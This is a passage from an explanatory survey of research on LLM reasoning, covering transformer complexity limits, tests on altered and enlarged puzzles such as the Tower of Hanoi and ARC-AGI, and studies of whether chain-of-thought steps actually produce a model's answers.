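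Li and colleagues confirmed this in the same experiment. Transformers that wrote out the order after every rearrangement solved the task as long as they had more than a small minimum number of layers. To test whether seeing the intermediate orders in training was enough to explain this success, Li and colleagues trained other networks to predict the same orders without being able to read back their own predictions, and those networks still failed. The content of the steps matters too. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a model prompted to write a row of dots before its answer does no better than one that answers at once. Their theory explains this, since a dot records no partial result.

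How much a transformer gains depends on how many tokens it may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out most of this, and later proofs have filled in the rest:

| Tokens written, for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can decide |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Anything a machine with a fixed amount of memory can decide in one reading, including the cups, but nothing that needs much more than n² steps of computation |
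| A polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |
| No limit | Anything that any computer can decide |

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can solve all of them by having it imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves a head along a tape and reads or writes one symbol at a time. The transformer writes one token for each step of the machine, recording what the machine wrote and which way the head moved. The hard part is finding the symbol under the head, because a transformer has no tape. The transformer adds up the past moves to get the head's current position, finds the last time the head was there, and looks up what the machine wrote then.

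Li and colleagues proved a related result with another construction, in which each written token is the output of one gate of a circuit, so T tokens are enough to imitate any circuit with T gates. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* that a transformer of constant size can solve basic mathematical tasks by writing out the derivation in ordinary mathematical notation.

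### What the proofs assume

The limit on a single pass applies only to inputs of unlimited length. For inputs up to a fixed length, a circuit could in principle store every answer, so the theorem excludes nothing. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) calculated how long an input a given depth can handle. By their construction, 32 layers can track a state such as the order of the cups through 107 symbols of input, and 80 layers can track it through about 440,000, with every four additional layers doubling the length. Some network of each depth could handle these lengths, but a real model may fail much earlier because it has not learned such a method.

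Real models also use numbers with a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32, while most of the proofs let the number of bits grow slowly with the length of the input. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to far more bits than anyone could use in practice. Li and colleagues proved that with a fixed number of bits, a single pass is restricted to AC0, a smaller class without majority gates. A network restricted to AC0 cannot work out whether a long string contains an odd number of ones.

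The positive results also rely on idealisations. Merrill and Sabharwal's simulation of a Turing machine assumes that all the attention goes to the best-matching tokens, which real attention only approximates, and that the model never writes a wrong token. It also slightly changes how the layers rescale their numbers. Even a "polynomial" number of tokens may be impractically large. For an input of 1,000 tokens, n² is a million and n³ is a billion.

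Many problems that people care about, such as finding the best schedule for a large airline, are probably outside P. No chain of thought of reasonable length can solve every case of a problem outside P, but neither can any other known method, and people manage with good guesses.

### What training finds

A proof that some setting of a model's weights solves a problem does not show that training will find that setting. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that a central challenge for the field is connecting the theorems to trained models.

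The gap is clearest in length generalisation, the ability of a network trained on short problems to solve longer ones. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2023 that a single set of weights can work at every length. But if developers train only on sequences of up to 50 swaps, a network that has the general rule and a network whose method fails at 60 swaps will do equally well in training, so the training examples do not favour the general rule. Li and colleagues did not test length generalisation, because they trained a separate network for each length.

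Writing out the order of the cups should help, since the model then faces the same small task at every step. But it still has to find the right swap in the list, and a model that has never had to find the 900th item may pick the wrong one. Lake and Baroni's small transformer, which could not repeat a disc nine times, failed at something far easier than any problem whose membership in TC0 is in doubt. Merrill and colleagues found that transformers did worse than recurrent networks on tracking problems easier than the five cups, where no theorem predicts failure. Complexity theory can't explain these failures, so the cause must be what the networks learned.

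Small errors also add up over a long chain. A model that is 99.9% accurate on each swap gets through 1,000 swaps without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

Some researchers want neural networks to do more of their sequential work internally, without writing text. In a looped transformer, the middle layers run several times before the model produces a token, so the same weights can provide more depth for a longer input. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2025 that a number of loops proportional to the logarithm of the input length is enough to solve the cup problem, and also to decide whether a chain of links connects two points in a graph. The number of loops grows in proportion to the rounds of pairing, and 1,000 swaps need only 10 rounds, while the simple written method needs 1,000 intermediate orders. Widening the network is a poor substitute for looping, because the width would have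 to grow faster than any polynomial in the input length.

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained networks of different depths on hard problems of this kind. The depth a network needed to learn them closely matched the depth the theory requires, so in this case training achieved roughly what the proofs allow. These were small networks trained on artificial tasks, and the result may not carry over to a language model that must learn such a procedure from ordinary text.

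### The sceptical claims, one by one

No accepted proof rules out human-level reasoning by a machine. People may still doubt that anyone will build such a machine, but they need an argument other than Gödel's theorem.

The theory supports the narrower claim that a transformer that answers in one pass cannot carry out arbitrarily long chains of dependent steps, and that making it wider will not change this. It only partly supports François Chollet's view of the trained network as a static store, because a reasoning model's weights are also static while it writes, yet with enough tokens it can, in principle, run any algorithm. Limited depth also doesn't explain errors in his example of carrying digits in addition. Addition is well within TC0, so a network that gets it wrong in one pass has learned the wrong method.

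Gary Marcus claims that networks need separate symbolic machinery to bind variables. If he means that a transformer cannot bind them without it, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction is a counterexample. It stores values, looks them up and applies the same rule to whatever it finds, using only attention and ordinary layers. Marcus can still argue that training on examples will seldom produce such a network, and these proofs do not count against that.

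Complexity theory sets no limit on the length of a written chain of reasoning, so it gives no basis for Rafael Harth's estimate that models could manage about four consecutive steps. Only experiments can measure how many steps a model completes before it makes a mistake it cannot repair, because that depends on what the model has learned.

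## How models do on altered, enlarged and unfamiliar problems

Researchers usually test how far a model's reasoning generalizes by changing a problem it already solves. A system that follows rules should get a puzzle right whether the girl in it is called Julia or Amina. If it can solve the puzzle with three objects, it should also solve it with ten, and it should be able to play an unfamiliar game once it has worked out the rules. A system that recalls familiar patterns should do worse the more a problem differs from its training examples.

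A lower score on altered problems does not prove that a model only recalls patterns, because people who follow rules also make more mistakes when a problem is longer or oddly worded. The drop is stronger evidence if people who face the same change do not show it. A steady score does not prove that the model does more than recall patterns, since its training text may have contained the altered versions too.

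### Changed numbers and stray details

The best-known test of altered problems uses school arithmetic. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) took 100 questions from GSM8K, a standard set of word problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times, producing 5,000 questions with the same logic as the originals, and tested more than 20 models from 2024 on them. Average accuracy fell by 0.3 to 9.2 percentage points, depending on the model. GPT-4o fell from 95.2% to 94.9%, which is too small a difference to be meaningful. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names.

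Scores fell much further with a second change, in which the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Scores on such questions fell by 17.5 to 65.7 points, and o1-preview, another reasoning model, had the smallest drop.

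A system that worked out what each number meant would not subtract the small kiwis. But nearly every number in a school problem matters, and pupils also learn to use every number they are given. Around 1980 the mathematics-teaching institute IREM in Grenoble told 97 primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked them how old the captain was. Seventy-six of them combined the numbers and gave an age. Most adults would presumably do better, but *GSM-Symbolic* did not test people.

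### Blocksworld in disguise

Planning allows a stricter test, because a program can check every step. In Blocksworld, a planning problem that AI researchers have used for decades, a hand moves one block at a time to rearrange stacks of blocks into a given goal arrangement. Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and their colleagues also made Mystery Blocksworld, which keeps the rules but replaces the familiar words with misleading ones. A model may have to "attack" an object or "feast" on it instead of picking up a block. A classical planning program solves both versions equally well, because it doesn't use the meanings of the words.

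In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati gave models 600 problems with three to five blocks. The best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of the plain problems, and none solved even 5% of the disguised ones, as we would expect from recall. The reasoning model o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. In an earlier study by the same group, roughly three-quarters of 50 people found a valid plan for a plain problem, so o1-preview was already ahead of ordinary adults on small, plainly worded puzzles. Nobody gave people the disguised version, and many would probably struggle with it.

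The result partly changed the view of Kambhampati, who had long argued that language models cannot plan and only retrieve something like a plan. His group called o1's performance a "quantum improvement" and began to treat reasoning models as a different kind of system. The group kept some doubts, since o1-preview solved only about 24% of plain problems with 6 to 20 blocks and often produced plans for unsolvable problems.

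Later models have narrowed the gap but not closed it. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning tasks as a strong classical planner. When they disguised the wording, GPT-5 and the other models did worse, though the drop was smaller than earlier studies had found.

### Football with the scoring reversed

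Disguised planning problems are both strange and fairly hard. *Absurd World* (Albright, Muktadir and colleagues, 2026) uses problems that are strange but easy. A model reads commentary on a penalty shootout with five shots per side and has to identify the winner. In some versions a team scores by missing the net, in others the lowest score wins, and in others the players shoot a net at a ball. Working out the result requires only counting to five and applying the stated rules instead of the usual ones.

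Albright and colleagues asked each of 14 models 100 such questions for every set of rules. The ordinary language models averaged around 90% and did worst when two changes were combined. The two reasoning models, a 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 and one from Nvidia, answered every question correctly. All 14 models date from 2024 and 2025, so there is little reason to expect the reasoning models of 2026 to share the ordinary models' weakness.

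Another finding is doubtful. Models did worse when the prompt began with three solved examples, which should have helped. But Albright and colleagues drew the questions for this condition from the half on which models had done worst in the first round, so harder questions may explain some or all of the drop.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Enlarged problems caused a much bigger argument. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, four of whom had also worked on *GSM-Symbolic*, published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. They chose puzzles because they distrusted contest mathematics. People had scored higher on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the 2025 exam was easier, but models had scored lower on it. One explanation is that the 2024 problems were in the training data.

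Their most discussed puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on the first of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, you move the top n − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk, and then move the n − 1 back on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

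M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

which gives 1, 3, 7, 15 and, in general, 2^n − 1. Each extra disk doubles the work, although the method stays the same. The table shows what this does to the length of an answer, at about ten tokens per move, and to the chance of writing out the whole solution without a mistake.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens | If 99.9% of moves are right | If 99.99% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
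| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0% | 4% |

Shojaee and colleagues tested models from early 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, usually with 25 attempts at each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The models could not run code. On small puzzles, ordinary versions of the models did as well as the reasoning versions or better. The reasoning versions did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds scored zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, scores began to fall at seven or eight disks.

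Some details looked worse than the scores. As the puzzles approached the size at which a model failed, it wrote a shorter chain of thought, though it had plenty of tokens left. Putting the correct method in the prompt made almost no difference. The number of moves a puzzle required also didn't predict its difficulty well. Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, nearly every time, but it failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. In that puzzle, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that the web contains few worked examples of this puzzle with more than two pairs, which would mean that the models relied on examples they had seen in training.

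### Output limits, impossible puzzles and tools

Within days, Alex Lawsen published a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). He says the language model Claude Opus wrote most of it. Lawsen made three objections, some better than others.

His strongest point is about the river-crossing puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution, and had marked models wrong for not solving them. They dropped these cases from a revised version of their paper, and replied that the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, where a solution does exist.

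Lawsen also argued that the models failed because they reached their token limit. This is true of 15 disks, which would take more than 300,000 tokens, and the revised paper leaves out puzzles with more than 12. It cannot explain failure at eight disks, where the answer takes about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts that the models failed well before the limit, and suggests that they chose to stop. He quotes one output in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. But on the eight-disk puzzle the first illegal move typically came at around move 40 of 255, and a decision to save space would not explain an illegal move.

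His third objection was that listing moves is the wrong test. He asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though he admits that he ran too few trials to draw firm conclusions. The Apple group replied that such programs are probably in the training data. That is a fair reply for this puzzle, since many programming textbooks include its solution.

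In *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini a river-crossing puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat that holds four, and let it run Python code. Its first plan was wrong, but it simulated the plan, found the mistake, switched to a method that keeps each pair together, and solved the puzzle. GPT-4o, an ordinary language model with the same tool, also began with a bad plan but did not detect the error. Without the tool, o4-mini could not solve the puzzle with five pairs and a boat that holds three, and sometimes called this solvable version "logically impossible". These are single cases, not measured success rates, but they show a model detecting and repairing its own faulty reasoning when it had a way to check it.

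### What was left after the reruns

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues at the Spanish National Research Council repeated the two disputed puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times at each size (*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, 2025). To avoid long answers, they asked for only a few moves at a time and started each request from the position the model had reached. Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of Gemini took turns and shared a record of the moves, they struggled from four disks and often moved back and forth between positions without breaking any rule.

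On river crossing, by contrast, Gemini solved cases with as many as 100 pairs once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only puzzles that have a solution. With a boat that holds four, two pairs can cross and one pair can row back, repeatedly. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings but no new reasoning after the first few. The hardest cases were four or five pairs with a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work and the solver has to search for one.

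The replies refuted the most dramatic part of Apple's result, but a smaller finding still holds. The reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably write out a few hundred moves that each depended on the ones before, even when the method was simple and they had plenty of room.

### Slips that add up

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer systems such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle, including sudoku and Rubik's Cube. Accuracy still fell steeply once the puzzles passed a certain size, often by more than 50%, and longer chains of thought did not reliably help. They reason that a system that follows an algorithm should get worse gradually as a puzzle grows, whereas one that matches patterns should fail suddenly.

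The Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of that idea, as the table of moves shows. A system that applies the rule correctly 99.9% of the time would solve the puzzle 77% of the time with eight disks but 2% of the time with twelve. Its reasoning is the same in both cases, but the twelve-disk puzzle takes 16 times as many moves. Utsho and colleagues give the same formula for compounding errors, and it undermines their test for any puzzle whose length grows this fast.

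DeepSeek-R1's scores fit this explanation fairly well. It solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of attempts, which corresponds to getting about 99.3% of moves right. At that rate it should solve nine disks about 3% of the time, or roughly once in 25 attempts, so a constant error rate is enough to explain why the Apple group found that it failed there. Other results fit less well. If every move carried the same risk of error, the first mistake should come at about the same point whatever the number of disks, but Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and fewer than 50 with twelve.

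Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a more careful account. They suppose that a transformer's attention is slightly inaccurate. When a task involves many similar tokens, these small errors add up, and the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. Their formula gives accuracy from the length of the task, c, and two numbers fitted to each model and prompt: a noise rate r, and the number q of directions in which the model could plausibly go wrong. If q is 2, the formula reduces to

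accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

When r is 0.0001, accuracy falls from 98% at length 50 to 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. The drop looks abrupt on a chart, although the noise is constant.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight repetitive tasks, such as reversing lists and adding numbers, using about 200,000 prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. It fitted most of the results closely, fitted some less well, and failed completely in one case. A formula with two adjustable numbers will fit many smooth curves, so the match does not prove that attention is the cause. But it does show that this kind of curve can be explained without assuming a collapse of reasoning.

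If slips cause the failures, shorter tasks and more checking should prevent them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system called MAKER that gives each move of the puzzle to a separate call to a language model and chooses among several answers by vote. It solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Its designers had already decided how to split up the problem, so the result is little evidence of whether the model can plan. But the model could clearly apply the rule to any position it was shown. *LEAD* (2026) uses a similar arrangement to study where long solutions fail. It has the model write out the position after every move, so that researchers can tell whether the model chose the wrong move or recorded a correct one wrongly.

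None of these studies gave people the same task, as Khan and colleagues complain. A person writing one move every five seconds would need 85 minutes to solve the puzzle with ten disks, and most adults would probably make a mistake without real disks to look at. But they would probably also notice that something had gone wrong and work it out on paper.

### Reasoning as coping with complexity

*Bridging Reasoning to Learning* (Samiei, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) proposes defining a model's reasoning ability as how well it keeps its accuracy on problems whose simplest solution is more complex than any in its training data. Simpler problems can often be answered from memory. Many people remember that 3 × 4 is 12, for example, but almost everyone has to work out 47 × 89 by following a procedure.

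They distinguish this from length. A row of identical letters is easy to process at any length, while a short logic puzzle can require many steps. In the river-crossing puzzle, for example, Gemini did better with 100 pairs and a large boat than with five pairs and a small one.

An advantage of the proposal is that more training data cannot settle the matter, because a tester can always pose a more complex problem. In practice, though, outsiders do not know what is in a commercial model's training data, so they cannot tell which problems go beyond it. Complexity can also be measured in more than one way. Samiei and colleagues base their measure on the length of the shortest description of a solution, and also count steps. A Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks is vastly harder than one with three if complexity is the number of steps, but hardly harder if it is the length of the description,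 since the same few lines of code produce both solutions. A model that can write the code but cannot list the moves would pass by description length and fail by number of steps.

People would not pass every version either. Samiei and colleagues say that humans can multiply numbers of any length "given sufficient attention and working memory", but with that condition they excuse in humans the same kind of failure they count against models.

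### Games without instructions

Unlike the tests so far, François Chollet's ARC-AGI series doesn't give the model the rules. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A rule, such as filling every enclosed space with yellow, turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps this format but often combines several rules or makes one depend on context.

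ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small video games with no instructions. Players have to try the controls, work out what counts as winning, and use what they learn in one level on the next. A score of 100% means finishing every game in about as few actions as people need, so a system that wins with many wasted actions scores lower.

| Test | People | Early machine scores | Later machine scores |
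|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Average person 64% on a public set | About 20% (2020); GPT-4o about 5% (2024) | o3 87.5% (December 2024); Gemini 3.1 Pro 98% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Average about 60%; at least two people solved each puzzle | Low single figures (March 2025) | Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.1% (February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | People solve every game | 0.5% (March 2026) | Claude Opus 5 30.2% (July 2026); GPT-6 Astra 62.7% (September 2026) |

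The human average for the first test comes from *H-ARC* (2024), by LeGris and colleagues, who gave the puzzles to more than 1,700 people. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, published the games' starting scores in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) and the July score in *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026). Costs also fell. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat o3's very expensive result on ARC-AGI-1 for 52 cents per puzzle.

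Machines have scored far below people when each new version was released, which supports Chollet's view that earlier high scores did not show general adaptability. But machines took five years to match the average person's score on the first version, and less than one year on the second. On the third, they went from almost zero to well over half of the available marks in six months. Some of that speed may come from practice. The test games are private, but developers who know the format can train models on thousands of similar games, which makes the task less unfamiliar than Chollet intended.

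### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two ARC-AGI-3 results for OpenAI's new model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model and which the foundation uses for comparisons. It scored 99.9% in a Provider Adapter harness, which has features that OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text available to it when it chooses its next action.

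A long game produces far more screens and moves than a model can use well at once, so something has to determine which of them stay in the model's context. The 37-point gap cannot come from the model's weights, because they did not change. Most likely, Astra could infer the rules of nearly all the games but, in the Standard harness, lost track of what it had learned. That would resemble the Tower of Hanoi, where models could make any single move but failed to keep a long series of moves in order.

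Which score measures the model's reasoning depends on what counts as part of the system. People use their own working memory when they play, and their scores aren't reduced for it, so there is a case for 99.9%. But Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% without help designed by its maker, so only 62.7% can show how far Astra is ahead. It also matters a good deal whether OpenAI designed those features for games like these, because software tuned to one test is closer to coaching, whereas software that manages context well for any long task is part of a general ability. The foundation said it was not claiming Astra is AGI, while OpenAI announced that its model "saturates" the test.

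By either score, some models can now work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. Even the lower score is more than a hundred times the best result from six months earlier.

### Which failures persist

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) collects hundreds of studies of how models go wrong. It distinguishes failures that come from the design or training of language models, failures confined to one subject, and failures that appear when somebody changes a detail of a problem the model otherwise handles well. Although the survey is recent, much of its evidence concerns GPT-4, GPT-4o and o1-mini, so it is a better guide to past failures than to current ones.

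Some of those failures have largely disappeared. GPT-3 mostly failed the tests psychologists use to check whether a child understands that other people can hold false beliefs. In a typical test, a boy puts chocolate in a cupboard, somebody moves it while he is out, and the child has to say where he will look for it. GPT-4o and o1-mini pass many of these standard tests, although Song and colleagues cite work in which small changes to the story still caused them to fail. Reasoning models now handle reversed scoring rules and short planning problems in plain words.

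Trouble keeping track of things has lasted longer. When a text gives one value after another for the same quantity, models tend to confuse the latest value with earlier ones, much more than people do. Disguised wording still lowered GPT-5's performance in late 2025, and some of the strongest models still failed at long puzzles without tools in early 2026. In *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey of more than 300 papers, Anand, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) list fragile multi-step inference and poor performance on problems unlike the training data among recurring failures. They add that progress is hard to judge, because a better score can come from the prompt, a search tool or a verifier as easily as from better reasoning.

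People also have several of the models' other weaknesses. The order of the facts, the first number they read and the framing of a question all sway models, which Song and colleagues attribute partly to training on human writing and on the judgments of human raters. These errors matter little when the standard is an average adult, unless models make them more often than people do. Very few of the studies put the same questions to both.

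## Whether the steps a model writes are the steps that produce its answer

A model's chain of thought may play no part in producing its answer, just as a pupil who copies an answer from a neighbour can fill in plausible working afterwards. Crossing out a line of the pupil's working would not change the answer. If the model's written steps are like this, its correct answers are weaker evidence that it reasons in Lawrence and Maasch's sense, where each conclusion has to come from applying a rule to earlier ones. The model might still reason inside the network without writing anything down, so researchers need to test both whether the text contributes to the answer and whether the network takes steps of its own.

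### Idle steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues measured how much each written step contributes in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* (2025). They slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how far this shifted its confidence in its original answer. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed as well. The step's score is the average size of the two effects:

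score = ½ × (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

Suppose changing a step lowers the model's confidence from 90% to 88% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 60% to 20% when they are not. The score is (0.02 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.21. The first drop alone would suggest that the step hardly matters, but the second shows that the model relies on it when the earlier steps are unreliable.

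Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps and had it answer from the rest, it kept most of its accuracy. When they deleted the highest-scoring steps instead, its accuracy fell quickly.

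Deleting a step from a finished chain also can't show that the model could have done without it while writing. "Let's try factoring" may be useless once the factored equation is on the page, but it may be why the model wrote that equation. Zhao and colleagues provide partial evidence on this. When they trained a smaller Nemotron model on the shortened chains, it averaged 488 tokens per MATH problem instead of 732, with accuracy unchanged at 88%. They call this a 66% reduction, but 488 is two-thirds of 732, so the reduction is only a third.

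Some steps that don't affect the answer are checks, which change nothing when they find no mistake. But Zhao and colleagues report a case in which they corrupted the earlier steps and left a correct check in place, and the model did not follow the check and gave a wrong answer. In another case, it followed the check and reached the right answer.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that a model typically becomes confident in a stable answer in a single step, well before its chain of reasoning ends. Stopping there shortened chains by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. The text before that point may still help produce the answer, even if the text after it does not.

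The steps also matter less when the model has nothing to work out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes tests in which the prompt suggests an answer, for example by saying that an expert thinks it is B. Without the hint, the model's chain of steps usually contained at least one that made a lasting difference to the outcome. With the hint, the model gave the suggested answer 95% of the time, up from 37%, and most of its chains contained no such step.

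### Records from the wrong maze

Subbarao Kambhampati's group makes the most sweeping case against treating the steps a model writes as reasoning. Its main experiment, reported in *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), uses mazes because a program can check every step. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Each example contained a maze, a record of how a standard search program called A* had explored it, and the correct path. For another set of models, they shuffled the records so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze.

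| Training examples | Correct paths, same kind of maze | Correct paths, open caves |
|---|---|---|
| Maze and path only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| With the right search record | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| With another maze's search record | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The models trained on shuffled records wrote a search unrelated to the maze they were given, then usually gave a correct path. In a second pair of models, trained on a less orderly kind of maze, the one with shuffled records solved 95.4% of the caves and the one with the right records solved 62.1%. Even models trained on the right records sometimes wrote an invalid search before a correct path. Reinforcement learning made this more common for the model in the second pair with the right records. That model solved more mazes of the first kind, up from 40.8% to 63.7%, but the share of those solutions with a valid search fell from 89.0% to 52.1%.

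Kambhampati and colleagues conclude in their position paper, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2026), that intermediate tokens help because they follow a consistent pattern, and that their meaning to a human reader may be incidental. Accuracy dipped when models trained on a mixture of correct and shuffled records, which fits this view. Their claim is narrower than the title suggests. They accept that the tokens improve accuracy and deny only that people can rely on the text as a logical route from question to answer. Kambhampati's working hypothesis, he told Quanta Magazine, is that models do "approximate retrieval" from their training data, and that the extra text works like mumbling to jog one's memory.

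The maze result is surprising, but it concerns models that learned from the start to solve mazes after writing an irrelevant record. Quanta Magazine describes the experiment as replacing a model's records with irrelevant ones, which could wrongly suggest that someone swapped the text just before the model answered. The models might have learned to use the extra tokens for calculations that the text does not express.

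*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), which William Merrill co-wrote, found that on some tasks a model can compute its answer without writing out the steps, using rows of dots in their place. Dots let a transformer do more work in parallel, but they record no partial results, so they should not help with a long sequence of steps that each depend on the one before.

### Steps that models cannot do without

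*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of sequence with the five-cup problem. A model receives a list of rearrangements, each equivalent to an even number of swaps, and must give their combined result. There are 60 possible results, so a random guess is right 1.7% of the time.

As in Li and colleagues' experiment, small transformers solved the problem when they wrote out every running result, this time without a mistake on lists of up to 128 rearrangements. When the researchers replaced the finished chain with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Replacing the chain also removes the final answer at its end, so this drop alone doesn't show that the earlier steps mattered. But every step did matter in this task, because models trained to answer without a chain failed on long lists, and models trained to write only some of the running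 results did no better than guessing.

He and his colleagues also prove that, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, irrelevant text cannot enable a transformer to solve sufficiently long problems of this kind, however it was trained. The maze result must therefore depend on something about mazes or the sizes tested, and can't be a general rule about chains of thought.

The same contrast appears in large models. When the rearrangements were presented as rotations of an object, Qwen3-32B answered correctly 62% of the time with four rotations and 29% with eight. With no chain, or with filler in its place, it never scored above 3%. In ordinary mathematics, replacing the chain lowered four open models' accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a sample of competition problems. It lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME by 82 points.

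If the model had settled on its answers at the start and written the working as decoration, it should have been able to answer after the first few lines. He and colleagues cut Qwen3-32B's AIME chains short and made it answer:

| Share of the chain kept | Correct answers | Correct answer already in the text |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

For most of these problems, the model did not have the answer until it had written much of the chain. Kambhampati argues that describing the steps before the solution would be harder for a language model than guessing it, but these models are bad at guessing the solutions to hard problems.

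Reordering the sentences in a finished chain of thought changed the results by only 4.5 points at most. This doesn't show that the steps had no effect on the answer, because the model had already worked out the answer and only had to find the sentence that contained it.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) measures how much each sentence in a model's reasoning changes its answer. The researchers stopped a model after each sentence, had it answer 100 times, and compared those answers with the ones it gave when stopped one sentence earlier. Sentences that carried out a calculation shifted the answers most. The paper cautions that an earlier planning sentence may already have determined the calculation, in which case planning matters more than this test suggests.

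Both sides can be right if the text stores a model's intermediate results without explaining them faithfully. *State over Tokens* (2025) takes this view, proposing that each pass through the network starts afresh and that the tokens carry the state of the computation from one pass to the next, whatever they mean in English. This would satisfy a definition of reasoning that requires each step to depend on earlier ones, but a reader could not check the steps by reading them.

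Researchers can run these tests only on models whose full chains of thought they can see and edit. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep their models' chains private. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI released a summary of the chain behind its unit distance proof, although Sébastien Bubeck told the magazine that the company had released the chain itself. Two human experts had rewritten the summary with the help of another model, so outsiders can't establish how much of the original chain had no effect on the answer.

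### Inside the network

Anthropic's researchers can examine their own models more directly. In their July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they looked for steps that a model takes without writing them down. For every word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which direction in a token's vector makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later. They could then see which words were active in the middle layers and replace one with another.

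One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model answered 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it was active in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped the spider component for the ant component and left the rest of the vector unchanged, the model answered 6. It had evidently identified the animal first and then used that to look up the number of legs.

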